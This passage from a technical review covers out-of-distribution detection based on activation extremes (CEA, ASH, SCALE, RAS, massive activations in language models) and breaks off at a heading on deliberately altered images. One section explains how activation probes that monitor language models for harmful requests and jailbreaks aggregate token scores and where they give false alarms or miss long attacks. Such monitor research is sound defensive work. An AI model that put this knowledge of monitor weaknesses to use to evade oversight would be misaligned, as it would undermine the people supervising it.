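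Most of the experiments use artificial anomalies. Following the theorems about scaled inputs, Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one variable in normal records by 10, 100 or 1,000. They repeated this with up to 50 different variables and averaged the results. One of the datasets, eICU, contains intensive-care records from many US hospitals, and the networks use them to predict whether a patient will die. The table gives AUROC in percent for two kinds of ResNet.

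| Normal data | Anomalies | Softmax confidence | With CEA | Mahalanobis distance | With CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | One variable × 10 | 47.9 | 69.5 | 77.8 | 77.6 |
| eICU | One variable × 100 | 30.6 | 87.3 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| eICU | One variable × 1,000 | 13.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled × 10 | 88.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial images | 0.2 | 74.4 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
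| CIFAR-10 | Other image datasets | 88.4 | 88.7 | 31.1 | 31.0 |

Without CEA, softmax confidence gets worse at detecting the altered records as the scale factor grows, which is the overconfidence that the theorems predict. With CEA it gets better, but at the largest scale it only matches the 93.6% that the Mahalanobis distance reaches without CEA. Several detectors stop near that figure, perhaps because some of the scaled variables were zero and multiplying them by 1,000 left them unchanged.

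Azizmalayeri and colleagues reasonably argue against simply using the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 with real anomalous images is 31.1%, which is worse than guessing. Softmax confidence with CEA does well on the scaled images and keeps its AUROC of 88.7% on the real ones. CEA is useful here as a safeguard for a detector that already works on ordinary anomalies.

The scaled inputs were built to fit the theory, so the large gains on them are little evidence of how often real anomalies behave this way. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, the gain on real image datasets is 0.3 points, and with CIFAR-100 as the normal data it is zero.

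Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested CEA on real tables of intensive-care records. They trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single US hospital, and vice versa. CEA improved softmax confidence by 41.1% on average, with a larger gain when MIMIC-IV was the normal data. They suggest that records from a single hospital are more uniform and make the network more prone to overconfidence.

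Adding the excess does not always help, even on scaled inputs. On a simple ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised detection performance from 14.3% to 90.0% with softmax confidence, but only from 3.9% to 4.4% with the energy score. This is probably because softmax confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a growing excess eventually outweighs it. Energy is unbounded and keeps moving in the "normal" direction as the input is scaled up, so the excess outweighs it only if λ is large enough.

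### Keeping only the largest: ASH

The method in Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called ASH, appears to contradict ReAct. It sets most of an image's penultimate activations to zero and keeps only the largest, often the top 10%. The threshold comes from the image itself, so the method needs no statistics from the training data. ASH has three main versions:

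- **Pruning only** leaves the surviving activations unchanged.
- **Binarizing** gives all the survivors the same value, chosen so that they add up to the original total.
- **Scaling** multiplies the survivors by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the survivors.

These are the FPR95 figures for the ImageNet ResNet-50, with the results for capping alongside:

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
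|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| ReAct | 20.4 | 24.2 | 33.9 | 47.3 | 31.4 |
| VRA | 15.7 | 26.9 | 37.9 | 21.5 | 25.5 |
| ASH, pruning only | 44.6 | 52.9 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 50.3 |
| ASH, binarizing | 14.2 | 22.1 | 33.5 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| ASH, scaling | 11.5 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 11.9 | 22.8 |

ASH and VRA have lower average false positive rates than ReAct, but much of the difference comes from Textures. Without that dataset, the average is 26.1% for ReAct, 26.8% for VRA and 26.4% for ASH with scaling. Only ASH with binarizing still beats ReAct, at 23.2%. Since about a quarter of the Textures images show ImageNet objects, a detector that accepts only 11.9% of them must be rejecting many images that it should accept.

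Pruning alone gains little, so most of the improvement must come from scaling the surviving values. In the example with five activations, keeping the two largest gives a logit of 1.9 for the normal image and 3.7 for the spiked one, so the anomaly looks more normal than the normal image. Scaling changes the logits to 15.6 and 10.9, which restores the right order.

Djurisic and colleagues also replaced the activations left after pruning with random numbers between 0 and 10. When they pruned 65% of the activations, the average FPR95 was 45.4%, much worse than with binarizing but still better than with the plain energy score. Knowing which units are among the most active therefore helps detection even without their exact values.

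ASH's scaling reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 75.0% when applied after the penultimate layer, but to 5.2% when applied in the third of the network's four blocks.

### Amplifying without pruning: SCALE

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* that ASH works because of its scaling factor. Their method, SCALE, multiplies all activations by ASH's factor exp(r) and prunes nothing, as in the example. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 76.2%, because multiplying all activations by the same number rarely changes which logit is highest.

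On the OpenOOD version of ImageNet, SCALE had the highest AUROC on near anomalies, at 81.4%, compared with 79.6% for ASH, 77.4% for ReAct and 75.9% for energy. On far anomalies, SCALE and ASH both had 96.5%, and ReAct had 93.7%.

The factor also resolves the apparent conflict with ReAct. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) explains that the factor is small when a few large units hold most of the activation and large when many units share it. SCALE therefore boosts a spiked image less than a normal one, even though it makes the largest activations larger. ReAct's capping also puts the spiked image at a disadvantage, because it removes part of the spike.

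To justify SCALE, Xu, Chen and colleagues model the activations as Gaussian values with the negatives set to zero. They assume that the mean divided by the standard deviation is higher for normal images than for anomalous ones, which they confirmed on ImageNet. They then prove that, for a suitable choice of how many activations count as "largest", the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total in normal images.

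SCALE assumes that activation is more evenly spread in normal images than in anomalous ones. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested this assumption on the four main OpenOOD setups in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In three of them, the reverse was true for most choices of percentile, so SCALE boosted the wrong images. Studies also disagree on whether pruning alone hurts detection. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that AUROC falls steadily as more activations are removed, while Djurisic and colleagues and Guglielmo and Masana both measured small gains on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

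### Where these methods stand

Guglielmo and Masana compared energy, ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE, but not VRA or CEA, on eight combinations of network and dataset. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over near and far anomalies, for five of these combinations. The last row is their own method, RAS. All columns except the first are for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
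|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.0 | 84.0 | 76.8 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| ReAct | 89.3 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| ASH, scaling | 82.9 | 89.7 | 56.2 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 85.2 | 90.4 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| RAS | 90.2 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

Amplifying the largest activations works best on ResNet-50, where researchers developed most of these methods, but on CIFAR-10 it does worse than leaving them unchanged. Xu, Chen and colleagues had reported a clear gain for SCALE on CIFAR-10, but with a DenseNet and an older group of anomaly sets that includes resized LSUN. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, ASH does far worse than guessing, usually rating anomalies as more normal than normal images. *CORE* (2026) also warns that rules tuned for one architecture can be destructive on another.

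The failures on newer networks occur because their penultimate activations can be negative, which makes the ratio r meaningless. After ReLU, r is at least 1. But for activations of 2, 1, −1 and −1.5, the sum is 0.5 and the two largest add up to 3, so r is 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. If the last value were −2.5, r would be negative.

Kim and colleagues instead compute the ratio from absolute values, which gives 1.57 for the first of these cases. They did this after plotting the activations of several such networks and finding that anomalous images produced heavier tails on both sides of zero. The corrected ratio separates normal from anomalous images on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. On two other transformers the separation was poor or looked worse than before, yet detection still improved, so the ratio does not fully explain the gain.

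ReAct is the steadier choice across architectures, but it can also make detection worse. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) added ReAct and ASH to nine existing scores on VGG-13 and ResNet-18. ReAct worsened the average of the paper's risk measure for every score on both networks, although it helped in some tests with CIFAR-100. ASH changed little. The paper applied both methods to the feature maps before the last pooling step, but Sun and colleagues had found that ReAct works best on the penultimate layer, so the results may understate how well it works.

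Several newer methods combine these changes with other information. Zöngür and colleagues pair a shaping step with a distance. The shaping step does well on iNaturalist, SUN and Places but lags on Textures, where the distance makes up for it. The combination improves on SCALE by 1.0 point of AUROC and 4.9 points of FPR95. *Catalyst* (2026) computes its scaling factor from statistics of each channel before averaging. On a DenseNet-101, Catalyst combined with ReAct had an average FPR95 of 8.4% with the channel maximum and 8.5% with the standard deviation, so the maximum had no real advantage over a measure of spread. The average for SCALE was 19.9%.

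RAS gives the clearest test of whether the size of the extremes matters. It sorts the activations of each normal image, then averages them across many images at each rank to get a typical largest value, a typical second-largest value and so on. It replaces each activation in a new image with the typical value for its rank. All images then have the same set of activation values, including the same maximum, and differ only in which units hold them.

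Even so, RAS beats plain energy in all eight of Guglielmo and Masana's combinations. The sizes of the activations therefore often hurt the energy score more than they help it, and the order of the units carries much of the signal. On the ResNet-50, however, SCALE reaches 90.4% against 86.6% for RAS, which suggests that the spread of activation over the units contains information that the order alone does not.

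## Evidence from transformers and language models

Most experiments on extreme activations use convolutional image classifiers, and there is little direct evidence for transformers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried CEA on transformers for tables of measurements, and Atienza and colleagues tried SPADE on a vision transformer. *EAGLE* (Peng, Huang and Choi, 2026) combines extreme value theory with a language model that also accepts images. None of these studies fits an extreme value distribution to a language model's own activations. Such a fit would be hard to interpret because in many language models the same few units produce the largest values for every text.

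### What changes in a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each one. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence gives a grid of 40,960 activations per layer. The global maximum is the largest activation in this grid. A longer text has a larger grid, which raises the false-alarm rate just as a larger image does.

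Attention makes activations at different tokens more dependent because it updates each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. One attention step can give distant tokens a common component, whereas convolutions link only nearby positions until the network gets deep.

Layer normalization removes some of the signal that detectors like XOOD rely on. In the common variant RMSNorm, the network divides each token's activations by their root mean square and then applies a learned scale to each unit. If all of a token's activations become ten times larger, the normalized values stay the same. With 4,096 units, no normalized value can exceed √4,096, or 64, before the learned scaling. The largest normalized value before scaling therefore measures how concentrated a token's activation is rather than its overall strength.

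### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of activations in many language models are thousands of times larger than the typical one. They ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens through two models and measured how much the activations at fixed ranks vary from text to text (mean ± standard deviation):

| Model | Largest in magnitude | Second largest | Median-sized |
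|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | −787.8 ± 8.0 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The global maximum of LLaMA2-7B and the global minimum of LLaMA2-13B are therefore nearly constant. An ordinary activation in LLaMA2-7B could rise from 0.2 to 200 without changing the maximum. LLaMA2-13B's maximum is a little more promising, because both of the model's massive activations are negative and the next largest magnitudes are only around 50.

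The massive activations also occur in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in two of the 4,096 units, at the first token and at the first period or line break. A text with neither a period nor a line break has two of them instead of four. They emerge abruptly after the second layer and fade only in the last few layers.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what these values do by changing the four massive activations of LLaMA2-7B. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

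Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations in the language model Qwen3-4B arise in one layer, on the first token. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the first token is whatever word the text begins with. Even so, after that layer the first token's activations point in nearly the same direction for every input compared. According to Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, the output of one feed-forward step contains massive activations once the value of a single input channel is large enough, or small enough in some models.

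The theorem about maxima gives no reason to expect a GEV to fit such values, because the same unit nearly always has the largest activation. This resembles the earlier example, where one particular draw out of 1,024 always exceeded the rest.

Massive activations can also be mistaken for a heavy tail. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) found that kurtosis rose from 9 at a transformer's input to 271 at layer 11. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and grows when a few values dominate. But 767 standard Gaussian values plus one constant of 15 have a kurtosis of about 41 without a heavy tail. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore measures the size of the outliers separately from their dependence on the input, which is the property a detector needs.

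Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in large CLIP and DINOv2 vision transformers, in fixed units but at varying image patches. They found none in MAE, another vision transformer, but one of its units had large activations at every patch and would also dominate a maximum taken over all units and patches.

An anomalous input could still trigger an extra massive activation at an unusual token, which would be a usable signal. The constancy results provide little evidence about this because Sun, Chen and colleagues measured ordinary text.

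### Excluding or standardizing the massive units

A detector only reads activations, so it can ignore the massive units even though the network needs them. It must first identify them. For transformers that generate video, *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) takes each unit's largest magnitude over all tokens and marks the unit as massive if this peak is more than three standard deviations above the average over units and over 50 times the mean. The rule picks out one unit in CogVideoX-5B, with a peak of 412.5, and one in Wan2.1-1.3B, with a peak of only 45.4. The second unit would fail the definition of Sun, Chen and colleagues, who require a magnitude above 100, so a cutoff that works for one model may not suit another.

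The alternative is to standardize every unit by its own mean and spread on normal data. Suppose LLaMA2-13B's largest massive activation moves from −1,277.5 to −1,350, a shift of 5 standard deviations, and a median-sized activation moves from −0.3 to 5.7, a shift of 10. The raw extremes show only the first, a change of 6%, although the second is twice as large in standardized units. The largest standardized value is also closer to what the theorem describes, because many units now have a similar chance of producing it. XOOD's standardization would not achieve this because it applies to the layer's maximum and minimum rather than to each unit, so it would mostly track small fluctuations in a few units.

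*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that standardizing by the standard deviation can compress the tails that detectors rely on, and that using the median and the median absolute deviation instead can preserve them. For example, if 99 calibration values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one stray value is 50, the standard deviation of all 100 is about 5. A new value of 10 is then less than two standard deviations from the mean, instead of ten.

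Another option is to prevent the problem in training. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave a small GPT-2 model extra learned parameters in its attention step, and it reached the same performance without developing massive activations. Shi and colleagues instead mask some units on their way into the attention step, which raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 53.8% to 54.3%. These experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks, and whether any of the remedies improves anomaly detection is an open question.

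### CEA and SPADE on transformers

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran their CEA test with artificially scaled records on both a transformer and the ResNet. The table gives the transformer's AUROC in percent, with the gain on the ResNet for comparison. The second dataset concerns diabetic eye disease.

| Normal data | Scaling | CEA's gain on the ResNet | Transformer, softmax confidence | Transformer, with CEA | Transformer, Mahalanobis distance |
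|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | × 10 | 21.6 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 63.3 |
| eICU | × 1,000 | 80.4 | 71.7 | 73.5 | 90.7 |
| Diabetic eye disease | × 10 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 39.9 | 84.3 |
| Diabetic eye disease | × 1,000 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 91.3 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the small gains to the transformer's resistance to overconfidence, which leaves CEA little to correct. That explanation fits the eICU rows, where softmax confidence improves as the scaling grows, but not the third row. There, the altered records look more normal than the real ones by softmax confidence, which scores 38.4%, yet CEA adds only 1.5 points. The Mahalanobis distance reaches 84.3% on the same records, so the penultimate activations do change, but they seem not to exceed their usual maximum, perhaps because of layer normalization. Azizmalayeri and colleagues leave text data to future work.

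SPADE, which fits a tail to nearest-neighbor distances, does better on a vision transformer, though unevenly. These are its AUROC figures in percent for three networks with CIFAR-10 as the normal data:

| Anomalies | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.4 | 76.0 | 96.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 93.6 | 89.4 | 94.5 |
| SVHN | 92.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Textures | 92.0 | 80.5 | 99.97 |
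| Places | 91.0 | 72.1 | 99.7 |

At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies, the transformer version of SPADE wrongly rejects 0.06% of normal images when the anomalies are textures and 35% when they are house numbers. The comparison includes only one other detector, CIDER, which trains the network specifically for the task and does worse than SPADE on every dataset. It doesn't include a plain nearest-neighbor score on the same transformer, so the results show that the transformer's activations separate most of these datasets well, but they don't show that the tail fit contributes anything.

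### EAGLE: a GEV threshold next to a language model

Peng and colleagues address the inspection of manufactured goods. Language models that accept images can describe a defect in words, but they often overlook one. EAGLE therefore pairs such a model with PatchCore, an existing defect detector built on a convolutional network, and fits the extreme value distribution to PatchCore's scores:

1. PatchCore computes activations for each patch of the normal training images and stores about 10% of them.
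2. It scores each patch by the distance to the nearest stored one, and each image by its largest patch distance.
3. EAGLE fits a GEV to the scores of the normal training images and sets the threshold at the fitted 98% quantile.
4. The language model receives a sentence stating whether PatchCore predicts a normal or an abnormal image. For abnormal predictions it also gets a copy of the image with red boxes around the suspicious regions.
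5. If the score lies between the threshold and the largest score of any normal training image, EAGLE increases the language model's attention to the image.

The GEV thus describes the largest of many distances in a convolutional network, not the language model's activations. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of defects caught and the percentage of normal images accepted. The test sets are MVTec-AD and VisA, two collections of product photographs.

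| Detector | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (language model) alone | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| PatchCore alone | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| EAGLE with Qwen2.5-VL | 94.4 | 86.5 |

EAGLE performs much better than the language model alone, but most of that gain comes from PatchCore, which outperforms EAGLE on VisA. Peng and colleagues argue that the language model does more than repeat PatchCore's classification. That may be true of Qwen2.5-VL, but on a third dataset, EAGLE with LLaVA-1.5 has exactly the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score as PatchCore alone.

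Extreme value theory did not improve results in a comparison that used InternVL3 as the language model. A threshold from the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution scored 92.9% on MVTec-AD and 87.8% on VisA, while a threshold three standard deviations above the mean scored 93.1% and 88.3%. This is unsurprising because estimating a 98% quantile requires little extrapolation.

The threshold also doesn't always produce the intended false-alarm rate. On leather, PatchCore caught every defect but had a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, so it accepted only about 56% of normal images instead of the intended 98%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation in the texture. The calibration may also contribute, because training patches, unlike patches from new images, can closely match stored patches from their own image.

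### The largest token score in a prompt

Developers also monitor language models for harmful requests, and these monitors often use maxima. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that scores the activations at each token. The probe then combines the token scores into one score per prompt. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including the mean, the maximum, and the maximum of averages over short windows. These maxima are taken over learned scores, so a high value means that a token resembles the harmful training examples, not that its activations are unusually large.

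Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested such probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes and set the thresholds on short prompts, then ran the probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, made by adding large amounts of code to short requests.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
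|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Single highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Maximum of averages over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The mean fails because a 100-token request makes up only about 0.01% of such a prompt. The maximum catches every long attack, but it has far more chances of a false alarm on a long prompt. Its false alarm rate rose from 1.12% on short prompts to 82% on long ones. By the same calculation as for larger images, this is the increase expected if each long prompt contained about 150 independent short ones. The rate depends heavily on the probe, and a similar probe with fewer learned scores flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts.

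Averaging over ten tokens helps because one stray token adds only a tenth of its score to the average, while a harmful passage raises all ten scores. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments. An attention-based probe trained on long prompts did about as well, with 1.17% false alarms and 1.34% missed attacks, but cost 22 times as much to train.

Another remedy is to raise the threshold for longer prompts, as for larger images. With an exponential-type tail, the threshold must be about 5 scale units higher to offset 150 times as many independent chances of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues use one threshold for all lengths. But a higher threshold would miss more of the weaker attacks in long prompts, which the ten-token average can still catch.

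Isolated high scores cause false alarms in shorter texts too. A harmless question from a biologist can contain the same technical terms as a request for help with a biological weapon. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) describes a probe that averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, instead of emphasizing a few top scores as is usual. Training also penalized uneven scores on harmless conversations. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 35.55% more of the harmful ones, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives. On a broader set of high-stakes conversations about a tenth as long, the gain over the closest earlier probe was about one point or less on a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-alarm rates.

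Other detectors don't use the maximum. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, estimate how strongly each layer represents a prompt as unsafe. They then train a second network on safe prompts only to reproduce the pattern of these estimates across layers, and flag prompts whose patterns it reproduces poorly. The AUROC was at least 99.97% for five kinds of attack on three models. They argue that taking the maximum over layers would lose the relations between layers.

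*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that uses the average strength of the activations and the number of units above a threshold, in the layers where normal and abnormal prompts differ most. Trained on labeled examples of both kinds, it reached an average accuracy of 97.43% on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, and 82.69% on false statements by the model. The threshold in the preliminary study was only 0.2, so the count reflects how many units respond and hardly depends on extreme activations.

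## Inputs that maxima and minima misjudge

A detector built on a layer's maximum and minimum activations uses only two values out of thousands, so it misses anomalies that change only the others. A harmless change to a photograph, such as higher contrast, can also move both extremes far enough to cause a false alarm.

### Moving the values around

These two feature maps contain the same nine numbers in different places:

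```
Map 1               Map 2
-1   3  -1           3  -1  -1
-1   3  -1          -1  -1   3
-1   3  -1          -1   3  -1
```

Map 1 could be the response to a fence post, with three strong values in a vertical line. In map 2 they are scattered. Both maps have a maximum of 3, a minimum of −1, and the same sum, Lp norms and share of positive values, so the other statistics that Berglind and colleagues tried would not distinguish them either.

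Later layers may still respond differently to the two maps, depending on their filters. Suppose the next layer has a filter for vertical lines, with weights −1, 2 and −1 in each of its three rows. After ReLU sets negative values to zero, this filter gives 18 on map 1 and 0 on map 2. A filter with nine weights of 1 gives 9 on both. If the network averages each map instead of filtering it again, both averages are 1 and the difference is lost.

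XOOD uses the extremes of every layer, so it has several chances to detect the difference. But the drop from 18 to 0 affects the next layer's maximum only if 18 was the largest value in that layer. If another channel reaches 25 in both images, the maximum stays at 25.

Even a change to the whole picture can leave the maximum and minimum activations unchanged. If a layer had a copy of every filter in all four orientations, rotating a photograph by 90 degrees would produce exactly the same values, but in different channels and positions. Real networks do not have exact copies, but many have similar edge filters for different directions.

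*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that any detector that reduces an input to one score will flag some other sources of images exactly as often as the normal source, provided only that different normal images can share a score. Suppose half of all normal images produce map 1 and half produce map 2. A second source produces map 1 nine times out of ten, and a third produces map 2 nine times out of ten. The maximum is 3 for every image from all three sources, so a detector that uses only the maximum flags all three equally often. The proof constructs the other sources by changing how often normal images occur, so it does not show that any particular kind of anomaly will escape detection.

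Jaziri and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and found that several standard scores separated normal images well from corrupted images, attacked images and images of new objects. But the scores of these three groups overlapped heavily, so a score could show that an input was anomalous without showing how. The type of anomaly matters because an engineer may want to clean up a noisy image, discard a useless one and collect more examples of a new object. The researchers therefore record many statistics while a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise step by step, processes the input. This identifies the type of anomaly much better, but it requires training and running a second model besides the classifier.

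### Familiar parts in new combinations

Near anomalies often consist of parts that the network has learned to detect. Suppose a network trained on horses and tigers has one channel for the shape of a horse and another for stripes, and someone shows it a zebra:

| Image | Horse-shape channel | Stripe channel | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tiger | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Zebra | 4 | 4 | 4 |

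The zebra is new because both channels are strong at once, which the maximum does not show. This limitation would explain weak results on near anomalies, but not why XOOD-M did worse than guessing at telling the two CIFAR sets apart.

An upper threshold alone also misses anomalies with weak activations, which are common in some networks. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's penultimate-layer activations by size and compared the averages at each rank. The largest activations were weaker for anomalies than for normal images in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but stronger in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class version of ImageNet followed the CIFAR-10 pattern, so the direction of the difference seems to depend more on the network than on the data.

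Adding a second score can catch unusual combinations. In the example, the zebra is 4 units from both the horse and the tiger, so a nearest-neighbor distance flags it easily. COMBOOD adds such a distance to the extremes. This improved most results but takes much more memory. Storing 2,048 activations for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, whereas XOOD-M needs fewer than 5,000 numbers for a network with 33 activation layers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that keeping the activations of training images makes a detector vulnerable to privacy attacks.

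Another remedy, called outlier exposure, is to train the classifier to be uncertain on examples of anomalies. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised the AUROC on near anomalies for CIFAR-100 from 80.3% for softmax confidence to 88.3%. They attribute this gain to the training outliers being similar to one of the test sets. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it raised the AUROC on near anomalies by only 1.5 points and lowered it on far ones by 1.1.

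Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that it improved a ResNet-18's detection of most new kinds of image but could significantly reduce its accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### Harmless changes that move the extremes

A covariate shift, here called a harmless shift, changes an image but not its correct label. The vertical-edge filter from the earlier example, with weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row, shows how such shifts affect a maximum. The photograph contains one edge, where the brightness rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

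| Change to the photograph | Largest response |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Every pixel 0.2 brighter | 0.9 |
| Contrast raised by half | 1.35 |
| Edge blurred evenly over six steps | 0.3 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | about 1.4 |

Extra brightness has no effect here because the filter's weights add up to zero, but it would affect a filter with a nonzero sum. Contrast and noise raise the maximum, and blur lowers it. A detector that checks both ends of the normal range could therefore flag the blurred photograph as well as the noisy one, even though a person would label all five versions the same.

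Berglind and colleagues relied on this effect when they designed XOOD-L, choosing its distortions partly to produce "wide and smooth distributions of extreme values". Since its training treats distorted but still recognized images as normal, XOOD-L can learn to tolerate some harmless shifts. XOOD-M has no such step. However, a blurred dog and an anomalous image with the same extremes get the same score, so XOOD-L cannot accept one and reject the other.

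### Benchmarks with harmless shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested for this problem on ImageNet in a setup they call full-spectrum detection. They kept the usual anomalies but added three kinds of shifted images to the normal set: 10,000 images with corruptions such as noise and blur, pictures of ImageNet classes in other styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A good detector should accept all of these, but the AUROC of most detectors on near anomalies fell by more than 10 points.

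Guglielmo and Masana list results for each anomaly set in the same test. For a ResNet-50, the table compares their averages with Zhang and colleagues' results without the shifted images. All values are percentages.

| Detector | Near, usual test | Near, with harmless shifts | Far, usual test | Far, with harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 73.4 |
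| ReAct | 77.4 | 59.9 | 93.7 | 82.8 |
| OpenMax | 74.8 | 57.0 | 89.3 | 75.2 |

ReAct, which caps large activations, loses its small lead over softmax confidence on near anomalies but keeps a clear lead on far ones. OpenMax's performance drops more than that of softmax confidence in both groups, probably because shifted images are further from their class averages than the training images are. These tests don't include XOOD or COMBOOD, so the effect of harmless shifts on layer extremes is still unmeasured on this benchmark.

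Other experiments suggest that detectors respond to such shifts more readily than to new objects. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 images from 637 classes that ImageNet classifiers do not learn. The images come from the same larger collection as ImageNet, so they differ from it mainly in what they show. The researchers compared them with pictures of ImageNet's own classes in unusual styles. When both sets were about equally distant from ImageNet, recent detectors reacted more strongly to the unusual styles than to the new classes. The detectors reacted strongly to harmless shifts even when the network was untrained, with random weights, so part of the reaction cannot come from training.

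Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The network's prediction stayed the same, but the photograph's ReAct score dropped by 39.6% in a ranking against the new images. This is only one example, but it shows that a small change to a picture can lower its score this much.

A new camera can cause similar problems. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) presents 202,000 images taken with a real camera under different lighting and sensor settings, and reports that existing detectors do not handle these shifts. Its results also suggest that controlling the camera's settings can improve performance considerably without a larger network. Only engineers who control the camera, such as those running an inspection line, can do this.

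### Whether to flag a harmless shift

Researchers disagree about whether detectors should flag shifted images. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as normal and argue that flagging it is a mistake, because a system that withholds its answer on every flagged image loses correct answers. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag such images because the shift can make a network's answers unreliable.

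The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the alarm. The ResNet-50's accuracy was 54.4% on the mixture of ordinary and shifted images, compared with 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet images, so many of the alarms would have been useful to someone who wants to know when not to trust the network. Someone looking for new classes would count all of them as false. For a single image, the extremes measure how unusual the response is, not whether the label is right. Yang and colleagues report that no recent detector in earlier comparisons beat softmax confidence at catching wrong answers.

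Training the network on randomly altered copies of its images, a method called AugMix, reduces the problem. In the test with shifted images, AugMix raised the AUROC on near anomalies from 60.8% to 63.1% for softmax confidence and from 61.2% to 69.7% for another score, SHE. It also slightly improved accuracy, so its main drawback is that the network must be retrained.

MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and trains the network to choose a group as well as a class, had the smallest drop of the detectors in that test, from 72.9% to 66.2%. But it scored lower than softmax confidence when the test had no shifted images, and the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 72.8% instead of 76.2%.

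### Images that someone has altered on purpose

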